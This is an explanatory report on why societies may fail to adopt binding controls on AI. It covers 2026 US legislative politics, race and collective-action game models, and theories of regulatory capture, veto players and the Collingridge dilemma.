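# Governance impasse: why societies may fail to adopt controls on technologies they are racing to deploy

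## What a governance impasse is

A governance impasse is a lasting failure to adopt controls on a technology even though many of the people concerned want them. The failure results from how the actors' incentives interact. Artificial intelligence is the current example. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, four of the main American AI developers, were calling for a slower race. No binding federal law followed that autumn. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious bills under consideration, none of which Congress had passed.

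People often conclude from such cases that a competitive society cannot control a technology it is racing to deploy. Failure may indeed be inevitable, or it may be likely only under conditions that can be identified and perhaps changed. Or "impasse" may be the wrong word for ordinary disagreement and delay.

### The conditions

In this report, controls are binding rules backed by enforcement, such as a statute with fines or a treaty with inspectors, so pledges don't qualify. Six companies signed a White House commitment on audits and internal controls in September 2026, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the country as sticking to self-regulation. The accord was still nonbinding when officials and company leaders set its first deadlines in December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control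 Deadlines* (2026).

A governance impasse exists when many of those concerned think a control is desirable, someone has the means to adopt it, and incentives keep them from doing so. All three conditions must hold at once, and each takes some care to apply.

Desirability does not require unanimity, so it is unclear how many people must agree. It also matters what they agree on, because a majority can favour more controls even when no particular control has majority support. The Associated Press reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that lawmakers in both American parties thought more guardrails were needed. But some members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, while others wanted companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

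The means to adopt a control include legal authority and a workable rule. The United States clearly has the authority, since Congress and the White House acted together quickly in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 and again in the COVID-19 pandemic. It is less clear whether a workable rule exists, because a limit hardly works as a control if nobody can check compliance.

Incentives are the obstacle when a company refuses a limit on its own but would accept the same limit if the law bound its rivals too. If it would refuse even then, it does not want the limit. Anthropic has put itself in the first group. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a race to the bottom spurred on by commercial incentives. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who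 the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

### Ignorance, disagreement, delay and lax enforcement

A technology can lack controls for several reasons other than an impasse. For example, a town may not restrict a solvent because it does not know the solvent is poisoning its wells, and research can supply that information.

Honest disagreement about the harm is harder to tell apart from an impasse, because the people who disagree usually have something at stake. President Trump dismissed the September warnings as being about "things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would call a vote "if we had the solution", and cautioned against rules that Congress did not yet understand. If both men meant what they said, incentives were not what stopped them. Some of Trump's allies doubted the companies' sincerity and saw the alarm as a ploy by dominant firms to lock in favourable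 rules. Basu recounts that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, told the laboratories to slow themselves down if they were so worried. That is a fair test of sincerity only if a company can slow down alone without losing much. If it would lose its position, we would expect it to refuse to go first whether it was caught in an impasse or bluffing. How companies and politicians act when they have less to lose from restraint is better evidence than what they say they believe.

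In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. A slow legislature that is moving will eventually act, but one at an impasse will not act until somebody's incentives change. From outside, the two look alike for a long time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor by 17 September, which is compatible with ordinary delay. Twelve days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage even to introduce a joint bill before the election. That is somewhat stronger evidence of an impasse, although an election calendar is a temporary obstacle.

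Delay can do the same damage as an impasse if the technology moves quickly enough. Most measures in the strictest of the December bills would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait".

Lax enforcement is a later failure, in which a society has adopted a rule but does not apply it. The remedy is inspectors, budgets and courts. Lax enforcement can still contribute indirectly to an impasse, because few actors will give up an advantage for a rule they expect their rivals to break.

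### Difficult, stuck or impossible

"Society is unable to control this technology" can mean three different things.

It can mean that control is difficult: attempts often fail, and success takes unusual effort or luck.

A governance impasse can mean that the actors have settled into a stable equilibrium. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no party would have gained by changing its own move while the others kept to theirs. Everyone involved may dislike the outcome, but it persists because a party that departs from it alone gains nothing and often loses. The equilibrium can end if the parties move together or if a new law changes the payoffs.

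Or it can mean that control is impossible, so that no available change in payoffs, information or institutions would bring it about.

There is plenty of evidence that governing AI is difficult. Asked about AI legislation, Senator Rick Scott pointed to election security and the federal budget, neither of which Congress had dealt with, and wondered why anyone expected it to manage AI. Basu judged consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year" and probably until early 2029, which is a bleak forecast but one with an end date. Senator Mark Warner came closer to describing an equilibrium when he told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." His remark suggests that no one acts until a shock arrives, but it also implies that control is possible, since action follows the shock.

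None of this shows that control is impossible. A long run of failures could occur because control is impossible, but also because it is merely hard or because nobody has yet tried it under the right conditions. Establishing impossibility requires an argument that also covers the untried cases, and a single success under similar incentives would refute the claim.

People have long treated difficult agreements as impossible ones. David Hume wrote in the *Treatise* (1739–40) that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but that for a thousand people to agree is "very difficult, and indeed impossible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem*). His reasons are that the plan would be complicated and that each person would look for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. Those are good reasons to expect difficulty, and perhaps to expect a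 thousand neighbours to stay stuck, but they could show that agreement is impossible only if the neighbours had no government. Air pollution poses the same problem for millions of people, and *The Free Rider Problem* notes that the usual solution is to pass laws that force people to pollute less.

The caution runs the other way too. That some society once regulated its chimneys does not make the next case easy.

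### Firms, governments and rival states

An impasse can arise between firms, inside a state or between states, and Amodei's proposal for pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it) covers all three. The first step, which one company can take alone, is to give outside evaluators access much like that of employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally challenging and would need government support. The last step is an attempt at coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation and further voluntary steps by Anthropic.

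Where the companies need government support, the problem shifts to the government. A law that bound every domestic developer could resolve the problem between them, but it has to get past a legislature and a president with their own incentives, including competition with other countries. "Whoever wins AI wins", Trump said in September, and even Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who was working on a bill, stressed that the country could adopt guardrails without losing its lead.

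Whether a failure to act is an impasse can depend on whether we look at nations, generations or companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about climate change. Nations that persist over centuries would all be better off had they all cut emissions, but living people who are old and rich would not, because most of the harm falls on people who are young, poor or not yet born. Climate change is therefore a shared problem among nations but a worse one between generations, where one side benefits without bearing the harm. Similarly, several AI companies could be at an impasse over a limit that their own government sincerely does not want, and it would be a mistake to infer the government's motives from the companies'.

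### Collective action and two games

The incentives behind an impasse usually form a collective action problem, in which each actor's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off than joint restraint would. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) observes that failures to coordinate can block action even when everyone agrees on the problem. Missing information alone can cause such a failure, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral but go to different cathedrals, which a phone call will fix. A call would do little for two fishing fleets emptying the same bay, because each does better by catching more.

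Many of these problems concern public goods, such as clean air, which benefit people whether or not they helped provide them. A free rider enjoys the good but leaves others to provide it, either by spending money or, as with pollution and most controls on technology, by showing restraint. Free riding is tempting because a person can expect to get the benefit anyway if others hold back, and can't produce it alone if they don't. When everyone reasons this way, nobody provides the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is a free rider problem without any free riders, since there is no good for anyone to enjoy. An impasse in which every rival races is a problem of this kind.

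The temptation is strongest in large groups, where one member's share hardly matters. Frontier AI involves a handful of companies and, by most accounts, two leading states, so it is closer to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand. The small number should make agreement easier, but rival laboratories and governments often cannot learn each other's intentions as easily as Hume's neighbours could.

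With two rivals, the possibilities fit in a small table. In the tables below each rival ranks the four outcomes from 1st (best) to 4th (worst). The ranks give only the order of preference, with no indication of how much better one outcome is than the next. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 2nd, B: 2nd | A: 4th, B: 1st |
| **A races** | A: 1st, B: 4th | A: 3rd, B: 3rd |

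If B shows restraint, A does better by racing (1st instead of 2nd). If B races, A still does better by racing (3rd instead of 4th). B faces the same choice, so both race and get their third-best outcome, although both would have preferred joint restraint. Joint racing is the only equilibrium. Promises don't help, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. A penalty can help if it is large enough to change the rankings in the table, and Thomas Hobbes argued for a sovereign with the power to punish for this reason. Domestic firms have something like a sovereign above them, but states don't.

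The trust dilemma, which game theorists also call the stag hunt or assurance game, differs in the ranking of two outcomes:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 1st, B: 1st | A: 4th, B: 2nd |
| **A races** | A: 2nd, B: 4th | A: 3rd, B: 3rd |

In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side likes joint restraint best and wants to race only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and which one the parties reach depends on what each believes about the other. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection to fear in the stag hunt and to both fear and greed in the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance may ease that fear, for instance through verification, in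 which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

In both tables, it is an equilibrium for both rivals to race. Observing a race is therefore not enough to tell which game the rivals are in, or how hard it would be to stop.

A prisoner's dilemma requires that both sides prefer joint restraint to joint racing. If both prefer joint racing, the game is what *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies as Deadlock. Despite its name, Deadlock involves no impasse, because both sides get the shared outcome they prefer. In the paper's model, each round on its own is a Deadlock, and the race as a whole becomes a dilemma only once the accumulated risk from unsafe play is large enough. So people who disagree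 about how dangerous a technology is may also disagree about whether there is an impasse to explain.

### Three views

The structural view is that competition or domestic politics makes binding controls nearly unattainable while a race lasts. Katzke and Futerman describe some advocates of an American superintelligence project as believing that the race is inevitable. The contingent view is that impasses are real, but changes in payoffs, information or institutions can break them. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations shape market incentives. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest itself could drive countries towards a moratorium. The no-impasse view, which is roughly Johnson's, is that the absence of controls reflects reasonable disagreement or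 sensible waiting.

Much of the disagreement is over whether rivals prefer joint restraint to racing, and whether each would still race if it were sure the other had stopped. If they race out of fear, a lot depends on whether they can check each other's compliance without giving away secrets they need to keep. Another question is how often societies have controlled a profitable or militarily useful technology, and how long it took them. A strict rule in one jurisdiction may drive business elsewhere, or other jurisdictions may copy it. Some people expect alarm about a technology to force a law through, while others expect it to fade before it changes any votes.

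## The argument that competition between rivals rules out binding controls

The strongest form of the structural view assumes a technology that gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first. A company that comes second loses its market, and a state that comes second may have to accept the winner's terms. Restraint slows development because safety tests and security work take staff, computing power and time. No higher authority can punish rivals that cut corners. A rival can also promise restraint and carry on in secret, so the others have little reason to trust its promise. Each side therefore races, even if it would much rather nobody did.

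Each premise rules out a different way to avoid the impasse. If the prize were small, rivals could accept losing it, and if precautions required no sacrifice, they would all take them. An authority could fine those who cheated. Without one, rivals who could see each other cheating could still threaten to resume racing, and that threat might keep everyone honest. A decisive prize undermines even this threat, because the loser may be unable to retaliate.

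Companies are subject to a government that can regulate them, but on the structural view, a government racing against other governments will not slow down its own companies. The argument about companies therefore depends on the argument about governments.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A less capable team can therefore beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

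The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. A winner with s = 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, capabilities vary widely and that extra point is a small advantage. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any fully careful team, however skilled.

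The last parameter is enmity, e. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 both start out fully safe, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra one-point risk of disaster, which is a loss of half a point. The loss cancels the gain, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

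With five teams, the same cut still raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. But each team now wins only one time in five, so the expected loss from the extra risk falls to a fifth of a point. The gain exceeds the loss, so the teams keep cutting until s reaches 0.4. A victory is then worth only 0.4, so the gain from a further cut is also a fifth of a point, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

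In general, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or total safety if this value is 1 or more. Halving enmity in the five-team race lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

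| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close the runner-up is, and a leader with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, because the runner-up then can't overtake it even by dropping all precautions.

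More teams also usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

The result about information counts against the hope that openness will calm a race, but it concerns only knowledge of how capable a rival is. An inspector checking compliance would mostly look at how careful the rival is, and in the model no team can make its own caution depend on another's. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement requires.

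The model also doesn't include a regulator or a treaty. It describes what rivals do when nothing binds them, so it can't show that binding controls are impossible. The paper recommends merging teams and building trust, and it raises the possibility of agreements that would move the teams away from the equilibrium. Even without such agreements, competition doesn't always produce recklessness, since the two ignorant teams in the example stay perfectly safe at maximum enmity.

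### Societies that decline a useful technology

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, describes a process that takes longer. As an academic, he worked on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes how societies develop more than their choices do. Although historians who study an invention closely usually find people choosing between alternatives, scholars who look across centuries notice patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. One example is the spread of farming, which probably made the typical person's health and welfare worse for a very long time.

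In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe argued that both groups are right at their own scale. People can live as they like for a while, but their way of life needs resources and has to survive competition with their neighbours. Once one group adopts a technology that gives it an edge, the others must adopt it too or lose ground. Dafoe answered an old saying against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by replying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

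Actual defeats can be rare under this kind of selection because leaders imagine losing a war or a market and change course beforehand, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. The pressure can therefore be hard to see in any one decision, where it looks like ambition or ideology.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. In this telling, the Tokugawa shogunate gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without them for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

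Foreign military pressure did end Japan's refusal, but only after two centuries. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, attributed that long delay to the sea around the islands. A limit on AI that lasted a tenth as long would give researchers twenty years to work on safety. Selection of this kind makes refusal temporary, but how long it lasts depends on a state's neighbours. Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete, and so how willing leaders are to speed up the adoption of new technology.

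Using a technology under rules is also different from going without it. Japan fell behind because it had no steamships, but a country that required boiler inspections would still have had them, perhaps slightly later. Selection would work against such a rule only if the rule slowed the country down a good deal, and even then hardly at all if the country's rivals had adopted the same rule.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the popular statement of the structural view. Alexander takes Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses him as a symbol of competition that makes people give up what they value. One of the essay's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300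 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches the filter off earns $999, while the rest drop to $699. Others do the same, and eventually all the farms are back to earning nothing.

Alexander generalises from such cases that whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they care about, those who do so prosper and the others must copy them or disappear. He gives reasons why the world is not yet that bad, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination. Governments, for instance, stop arms races inside a country by holding a monopoly on force. Alexander fears that technology will erode some of these protections. The fish farm example cannot support that forecast, because any local authority able to inspect filters could solve the farms' problem.

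### Five conditions for a tragedy

A more formal version comes from an unlikely starting point, the length of the working week. Keynes predicted in 1930 that technical progress would reduce it to 15 hours within a century. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper first posted in December 2025, argues that long working hours and the race to build AI are failures of the same kind. Dasdan calls such a failure a structural tragedy and looks for five conditions:

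1. Several actors make their own decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and whoever seeks an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
5. Serious obstacles stand in the way of enforcement, such as the lack of an authority, poor monitoring or promises that nobody can rely on.

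In AI, the actors include laboratories, technology companies, universities and states. An actor that accelerates increases the danger for everyone and puts pressure on its rivals. It can take the market if they hold back, but has to keep up or become obsolete if they accelerate too. Dasdan argues that even likely winners should prefer joint restraint, because a disaster would hit them too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and a lead may not last. No world authority exists to enforce restraint, and developers can copy a trained model or hide the training of one.

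The third and fourth conditions together describe a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Whether rivals stay stuck when they interact repeatedly is a separate question. Earlier versions of the paper included the claim that they do in the main theorem, but a corrected version from November 2026 reduced it to a hypothesis. Dasdan now says that the third condition is argued, not derived, in the case of AI, and that the race may instead be an assurance problem (a trust dilemma).

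The correction came with a useful result about repeated play. Suppose all the actors hold back until they detect a cheat, and then race for ever. There are no false alarms and no other penalties. Restraint lasts if, for every actor,

(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv

Here G is what the actor gains by cheating once while the others hold back, and v is how much better off the actor is when everyone holds back than when everyone races. ψ is the chance that the others detect the cheating, and δ is the weight the actor puts on the future, from 0 to just under 1.

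Suppose δ is 0.9. If the gain from cheating, G, is three times v, restraint can last if the others have at least a one-in-three chance of noticing. If G is twenty times v, restraint fails even when detection is certain, because the limit is then nine times v. A decisive advantage matters so much to the structural view because it makes G enormous and may also end the game before anyone can retaliate. A greater shared danger, by contrast, raises v and makes restraint easier to sustain.

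Dasdan also grades the conditions and combines the grades into a "Tragedy Index", on which AI scores 3,981 and nuclear rivalry 1,000. The numbers add little, because the grades are Dasdan's own judgements and because a greater shared loss raises the score even though it can make cooperation easier.

The argument has a more serious tension when applied to AI. The case for always accelerating requires leads to last, so that falling behind means permanent defeat, but the case for joint restraint relies partly on leads being temporary, so that even a front-runner has reason to worry. If rivals can soon copy or steal a breakthrough, coming second is less disastrous and there is less reason to race. The danger of a catastrophe that spares nobody can still support the fourth condition by itself, but it also gives a developer a reason to hold back.

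### Why Washington and Beijing each refuse

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, says the two leading states, the United States and China, have different reasons for rejecting an enforceable agreement. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to restrict them through an international agreement. At present it prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The hope of building superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, underlies both positions. Either technology might give the first state to build it a strategic advantage that no rival could match.

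Other countries do little to break the deadlock. Chatham House describes middle powers that worry about losing access to the technology and have therefore become less willing to support strict rules. The United Nations works by consensus, which tends to weaken agreements, and it generally cannot overrule a sovereign state on technology.

Regulators' limited funding is a further obstacle. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. Regulators don't need to match that spending to oversee these companies, but testing an advanced model takes computers and skilled engineers, and regulators are short of both.

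China objects to one way of checking compliance, and a method that kept the model weights secret might answer that objection. The American objection, as described, has more to do with a preference not to regulate at home than with pressure from competition. Competition would explain it only if Washington holds back at home because it fears losing to Beijing.

Chatham House finds binding coordination "difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions", but does not rule it out. It suggests that durable governance may emerge only in a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination.

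### If the prize is smaller or the rivals are few

The argument depends mostly on the decisive prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models what happens without one. In the model, developers earn a little in each round, and whoever finishes first collects a large prize. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. Developers copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

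When the prize is large and close, speed matters most. Suppose unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones. If their risk of a setback is below about 33%, the developers as a group do better by being unsafe, and unsafe development spreads. Above about 78%, safe development spreads without any regulation. The dilemma exists only between those figures, where unsafe development spreads even though the group would do better by being safe. When the prize is far off, the earnings in each round count for more, and safe developers do much better, as do developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

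These figures depend on the model's simplifications. Welfare in the model means the developers' average payoff, so a race that is good for them could still be bad for everyone else. Even so, the paper undercuts the idea that any competition over a risky technology must produce an impasse. In the model, an impasse arises only when the prize is large and near and the danger falls in a middle range.

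*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out both sides of the debate over whether winning the AI race would bring a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence might cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles, or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. Against this, the paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts, and others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. A brilliant design would also have to go through procurement and production before it could win a war. Nobody can settle the question by observation, because nobody has superintelligence. The structural view therefore treats the decisive advantage as a fixed feature of the world when it is still a disputed forecast.

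The number of rivals also matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team in a small field is more likely to win and so bears more of the risk it creates. This is why the chance of disaster was zero with two ignorant teams and 60% with five. Members of a small group can also watch each other more easily. But in the model, two rivals who could see each other's capabilities still faced a 42% chance of disaster, so a small field is not enough to prevent disaster when enmity is high and the contest is close.

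### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the structural view can make a weaker argument that doesn't depend on a decisive prize. Dasdan suggests that firms may be unable to forgo even marginal efficiencies once their competitors adopt them, and that small differences in growth compound. But an economy growing at 4% a year takes about 35 years to become twice the size of an initially equal one growing at 2%. In that time, the slower country could copy the faster one's methods or reconsider its rules. Compounding therefore explains why restraint is under constant pressure, but does much less to explain why a country could not keep a safety rule for five years.

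A better reply is that leaders act on the prize they expect, and a president who thinks that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world has reason to race even if Fearon is right. Dasdan points out that falling behind can look certain and immediate while a catastrophe looks uncertain and remote, in which case leaders may gamble on speed. This is plausible, and it would explain why warnings from researchers have so little effect. But the impasse then depends on what leaders believe, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If the United States assumed otherwise and set out to win, it could start such a race.

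Defenders can also say that the number of actors will grow. The cost of training keeps most newcomers away from the frontier, but copying and running existing systems is much cheaper and getting cheaper. Within a few years, an agreement among today's leaders might have to cover far more actors. This is a real difficulty for limits on existing systems, but a smaller one for limits on the most advanced training, where the number of actors remains low.

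Even if every premise is true, they directly imply only that rivals will not restrain themselves voluntarily. Dasdan accepts that a verifiable voluntary pause of a year or more by major developers would count against this account of AI. A law with penalties would not count against it, because the law changes the incentives. Deposit insurance also changed incentives, by removing insured depositors' reason to rush to the bank during a run. Competition between companies is therefore a reason to adopt binding controls. It is a reason to expect no such controls only if the companies' government will not or cannot act.

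## The argument that domestic politics and timing block controls

A country with no foreign rivals could still fail to control a dangerous technology. Nobody abroad would profit from its restraint, and its government could impose rules on every company at home. But the government would still have to win a political fight in which the companies that bear the cost of a rule are often much better organised than the people it protects. If the fight takes long enough, the technology may become so widespread that nobody is willing to pay to change it.

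### Five firms against 300 million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained the imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that the free rider problem usually prevents people in a large group from organising to pursue a common interest, although political theorists had tended to assume that they would.

In an invented example, a proposed safety rule would avert $3 billion of harm that falls evenly on 300 million people, so each person would gain $10. The rule would cost five firms $200 million each, or $1 billion in total. The country would be $2 billion better off.

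Suppose that $10 million of lobbying lowers the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. If the rule would cost a firm $200 million, the lobbying saves that firm $20 million on average, so it gains even if it pays the whole bill and the other four firms contribute nothing. The five firms could also split the bill, and a group that small can quickly agree on how.

The public could match the $10 million by giving a little over three cents each, but somebody would have to collect the money from people who have mostly never heard of the rule. If money spent for the rule works as well as money spent against it, a $10 donation raises the rule's chance of passing by one in ten million, and the donor's own expected gain is a ten-thousandth of a cent.

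Olson's logic also covers catastrophic risks, at least among people who consider only their own interests. Even if the rule saved each person from a loss of $1 million, a $10 gift would be worth only ten cents to the giver. Having fewer victims would change the result. If the original $3 billion of harm fell on fifteen insurers, at $200 million each, every one of them would have as much reason to lobby as the five firms.

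Olson acknowledged that some large groups organise. A union can make membership a condition of the job, and a farmers' association can sell its members cheap insurance and spend the proceeds on lobbying. Members of small groups can also disagree. A firm that could comply with a rule more cheaply than its competitors might support it, because the rule would hurt them more.

### Rules that suit the industry

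University of Chicago economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries seek to use the state's power to prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise. Politicians need votes and money in return. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise to supply those votes and money more successfully than scattered consumers can. He concluded that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

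People now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) write in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that capture need not involve corruption. Regulators may rely on the industry for expertise or expect to work there later, and companies can influence which questions reach the agenda.

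Stigler's theory predicts both bad rules and missing ones. One of his examples was the American airline licensing board, which had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. A large AI company might similarly welcome a licence that cost every developer $50 million a year, if it could afford the fee and start-ups couldn't. A government captured by industry could therefore pass many AI laws without adopting the controls that most people want.

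Stigler's theory does not hold in every case. An essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among five weaknesses of his article. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that political distortion can make regulation worse than the problem it addresses, but only in some cases. The airlines, a compact and well-organised industry, became a counterexample within a decade of the article. Congress ended their protection by deregulating them in 1978, over the objections of most of the big carriers.

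### How many bodies must agree

Even a government free of industry influence may find it hard to change the law. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis counts the people and institutions that must agree to a change. In the United States these include the House, the Senate and the president. If four bodies had to approve a bill, and each had an independent 70% chance of doing so, the bill would have a 24% chance of passing.

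The bodies that must approve a law don't decide independently, and Tsebelis's account depends on how far apart their preferences are. For example, strictness could be scored from 0 to 10, with current law at 2 and each body accepting any new law closer to its ideal than current law is. A House with an ideal of 8 would accept anything above 2, a Senate with an ideal of 5 anything between 2 and 8, and a president with an ideal of 3 anything between 2 and 4. Only a law between 2 and 4 could pass, so the change would be small even though two of the three want a big one. If the president's ideal were 1, nothing stricter than current law could pass.

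On this account, an extra veto player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the others. A second chamber with an ideal of 6 would not change the range in the example. The account may also explain why Congress could act quickly in the financial crisis and the pandemic. A shock that moved the president's ideal from 3 to 6 would widen the range of possible laws from 2–4 to 2–8.

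Veto players make existing law hard to change, whether it is strict or lax. They would make a strong AI statute hard to repeal, but they also make it harder for the industry to get new laws it wants, such as a federal law that overrides state laws. A country with many veto players should therefore be slow both to adopt controls and to abandon them.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Delay matters more for a new technology than for an old one. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change a technology early on, but it can't yet foresee the harms. By the time the harms are clear, change is expensive and slow. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

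The information half of the dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict when it is new. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission that studied the motor car early in the twentieth century and concluded that its most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commissioners could hardly have foreseen suburbs, smog or traffic jams.

The power half of the problem is that a technology becomes harder to control as society adapts to it. Drivers buy houses that they can reach only by car, and towns close their tramlines. By Olson's logic, organized resistance to controls also grows, because few people depend on a young technology for a living, while a mature one has companies, suppliers and workers who will fight to keep it. Leaded petrol and asbestos both had such defenders by the time governments moved against them.

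Accounts of the dilemma often leave out Collingridge's remedy. Since nobody can foresee a technology's harms, he wanted decision-makers to expect mistakes and keep their decisions correctable, rather than ban the technology until its makers could prove it safe. He advised them to prefer designs that they can alter cheaply, look actively for signs of error, and avoid commitments that take decades to pay off. A utility that builds ten small power stations one after another can stop after the third, whereas one that orders a single giant station learns of its mistake only after spending all the money.

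Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed mandates for an emerging technology can lock in early assumptions. A statute is easier to correct if it has an expiry date or lets an agency revise technical limits.

The remedy works badly for harms that nobody can undo, since there is no second try after a catastrophe. Somebody also has to impose it, because flexible designs often cost more or take longer, and a company has little reason to accept this on its own. Still, a legislature that required flexibility early would face a smaller industry than one that waited. The dilemma is also less stark than its name suggests, because knowledge and resistance both grow gradually. For some technologies, there may be years when a government knows enough to act and can still do so fairly cheaply.

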